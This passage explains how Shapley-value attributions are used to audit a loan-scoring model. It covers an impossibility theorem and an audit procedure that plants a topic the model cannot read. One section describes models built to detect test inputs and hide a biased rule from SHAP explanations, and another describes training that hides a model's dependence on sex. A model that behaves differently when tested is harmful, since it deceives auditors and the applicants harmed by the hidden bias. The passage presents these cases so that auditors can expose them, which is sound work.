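Comprehensiveness ranks the second notice higher, while sufficiency ranks the first higher, as the Shapley values do. If either a short history or heavy credit use is enough for the full 4 points, the Shapley values stay the same, but each test now ranks the other notice higher. Correcting the late payments and the short history lowers the log-odds by only 3, while those two reasons alone raise them by 7.

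Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow for this, but their illustration uses an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. How a notice should treat joint effects remains open. The analysis also covers only tests that change the input to a fixed model, not tests that retrain it.

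### A limit on what attributions can show

An applicant might also ask whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can do no better than guessing on questions like this. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the efficiency axiom, with the model's average output on the reference data as the starting point.
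- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

It also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range the question is about. The set of possible models must include models that behave in any specified way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

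Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting a rise. For the worst-case models, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

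In the loan example, suppose a model reads only income, the reference income is $60,000 and the applicant earns $82,000. By completeness, income's attribution is the score at $82,000 minus the score at $60,000, say 0.05. One model's score might rise steadily from $60,000 to beyond $82,000. Another's might peak at $75,000 and then fall, with the same scores as the first at $60,000 and $82,000. Income's attribution is 0.05 in both, but a small pay rise would help the applicant only under the first. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any attribution, including zero.

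The attribution can still be useful. In the example, 0.05 is exactly what the applicant would lose if her income were $60,000. The theorem is about small changes near the current input, not the removal of a whole topic, and it guarantees a failure only if the analyst knows nothing more about the model. An analyst who knows that the model is linear, for example, can answer the question. Conditional Shapley values also fall outside the theorem when topics are correlated, because they break the linearity condition by moving credit between those topics, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know which topics the model uses.

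Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution showed which way the output changed, or whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the image datasets. They didn't test language models, though they say the proof extends to groups of features and to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

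Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, and the analyst wants to detect a change of at least ε over a range δ, then n random trials detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

If ε is 5% of Lδ, 22 trials are enough for a 90% chance. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and one example with ten features needs about 20,000. An auditor can't calculate this guarantee for a language model because L isn't known. She can still write twenty versions of the income section and see what the model does, which answers the applicant's question more directly than a Shapley value.

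### Models that behave differently under test

In 2020, Slack and colleagues built biased models that looked fair in SHAP explanations because they contained a detector for the artificial inputs that SHAP generates. Each model applied a biased rule to data about real people and switched to a harmless rule when the detector flagged an input as artificial.

The Shapley formula shows how well this can work. Suppose an application has ten topics, the detector never makes a mistake, and the biased rule takes 6 points off a real applicant's score because of a forbidden topic. Only the full coalition is a real application, so the penalty lowers v only when all ten topics are present. The penalty is therefore a unanimity game on all ten topics, scaled by −6, and the Shapley value splits it equally among them. By additivity, each topic's value is 0.6 points lower than under the harmless rule, so the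 forbidden topic loses no more than the others even though it is the only reason for the penalty.

Other tests can expose this model. Removing any single topic triggers the harmless rule and makes the penalty disappear, which should make the auditor suspicious. If she instead rewrites topics one at a time in natural language, the detector is not triggered, and the score rises by 6 points only when she rewrites the forbidden topic.

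Researchers later found ways to mislead an auditor without using a detector. Frye and colleagues hid a census model's dependence on sex through extra training alone. Shanklin and colleagues cite work on legal settings in which a provider can, without tampering with the model, choose from several defensible explanations one that is hard to contest. A bank could do this with topic attributions through its choice of reference input, value function or list of topics. An auditor should therefore fix these choices before seeing any results.

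### An audit with a planted topic

An auditor can test an attribution procedure on an input where she already knows part of the correct attribution. She needs the bank's model, a set of realistic applications and a small program that processes inputs before they reach the model.

1. **Plant an unread topic.** She adds a section about the applicant's neighbourhood to every application, written so that its rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the income rating. The program deletes this section before the text reaches the model. She treats the program and the model as one system, so the section is part of the input but can't affect the output.
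2. **Use two removal methods.** She calculates every topic's Shapley value once with a neutral reference input and once by filling in missing topics from those that are present.
3. **Remove topics singly and in pairs.** Starting from the full application, she compares each change in the score with the change that the Shapley values predict. She also rewrites each topic in natural language, in case the model reacts to the removal itself.
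4. **Vary the topic list.** She merges the planted topic with income, then leaves it off the list, with its text first always absent and then always present.
5. **Let the model read the planted topic.** She switches off the program and repeats the tests. If rewriting the neighbourhood section changes nothing while the income is stated, but changes the score once she has deleted the income, the model is using the neighbourhood to guess the income.

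Suppose the model turns out to be 6x₁ and the applicant's rating is 1 on both topics. With the program switched on, the auditor should find these numbers:

| Measurement | Reference input | Filled in from other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of income | 6 | 3.6 |
| Shapley value of planted topic | 0 | 2.4 |
| Fall after removing income | 6 | 1.2 |
| Fall after removing planted topic | 0 | 0 |
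| Fall after removing both | 6 | 6 |
| Value of income and planted topic merged | 6 | 6 |
| Value of income, planted topic unlisted and absent | 6 | 6 |
| Value of income, planted topic unlisted and present | 6 | 1.2 |

An attribution of what the model depends on should give the planted topic zero, so the 2.4 points are false credit from the second removal method at this correlation. If employment has a similar correlation with income and gets 2 points from that method, those points are not evidence that the model uses the employment section. The auditor should repeat the test at several correlations, because the false credit grows with the correlation.

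Testing with an unread topic can't show whether a procedure misses real effects. To test for that, the program can add 3 points to the score if at least one of two further planted sections contains a certain phrase. If both sections contain the phrase and neither does in the reference input, each should get a Shapley value of 1.5. Removing either section alone should leave the score unchanged, and removing both should lower it by 3.

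The number of model calls is manageable for a short list of topics. Five real topics and the neighbourhood section make 64 coalitions. The reference method needs 64 calls per application, and the other method needs 1,260 if the auditor uses 20 versions of the missing text for each incomplete coalition. These calls also provide the scores for the single removals, the pairs and the merged lists. The rewritten topics, the extra planted sections and the runs with the program switched off need more calls.

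Her report should give each topic's lowest and highest value for each removal method, rather than one average over everything. In this example, income always gets 6 points with the reference input, but between 1.2 and 6 when the method fills in missing topics. She should publish the false credit next to those ranges, along with the largest gap between a predicted and an actual change and the topics that produced that gap.
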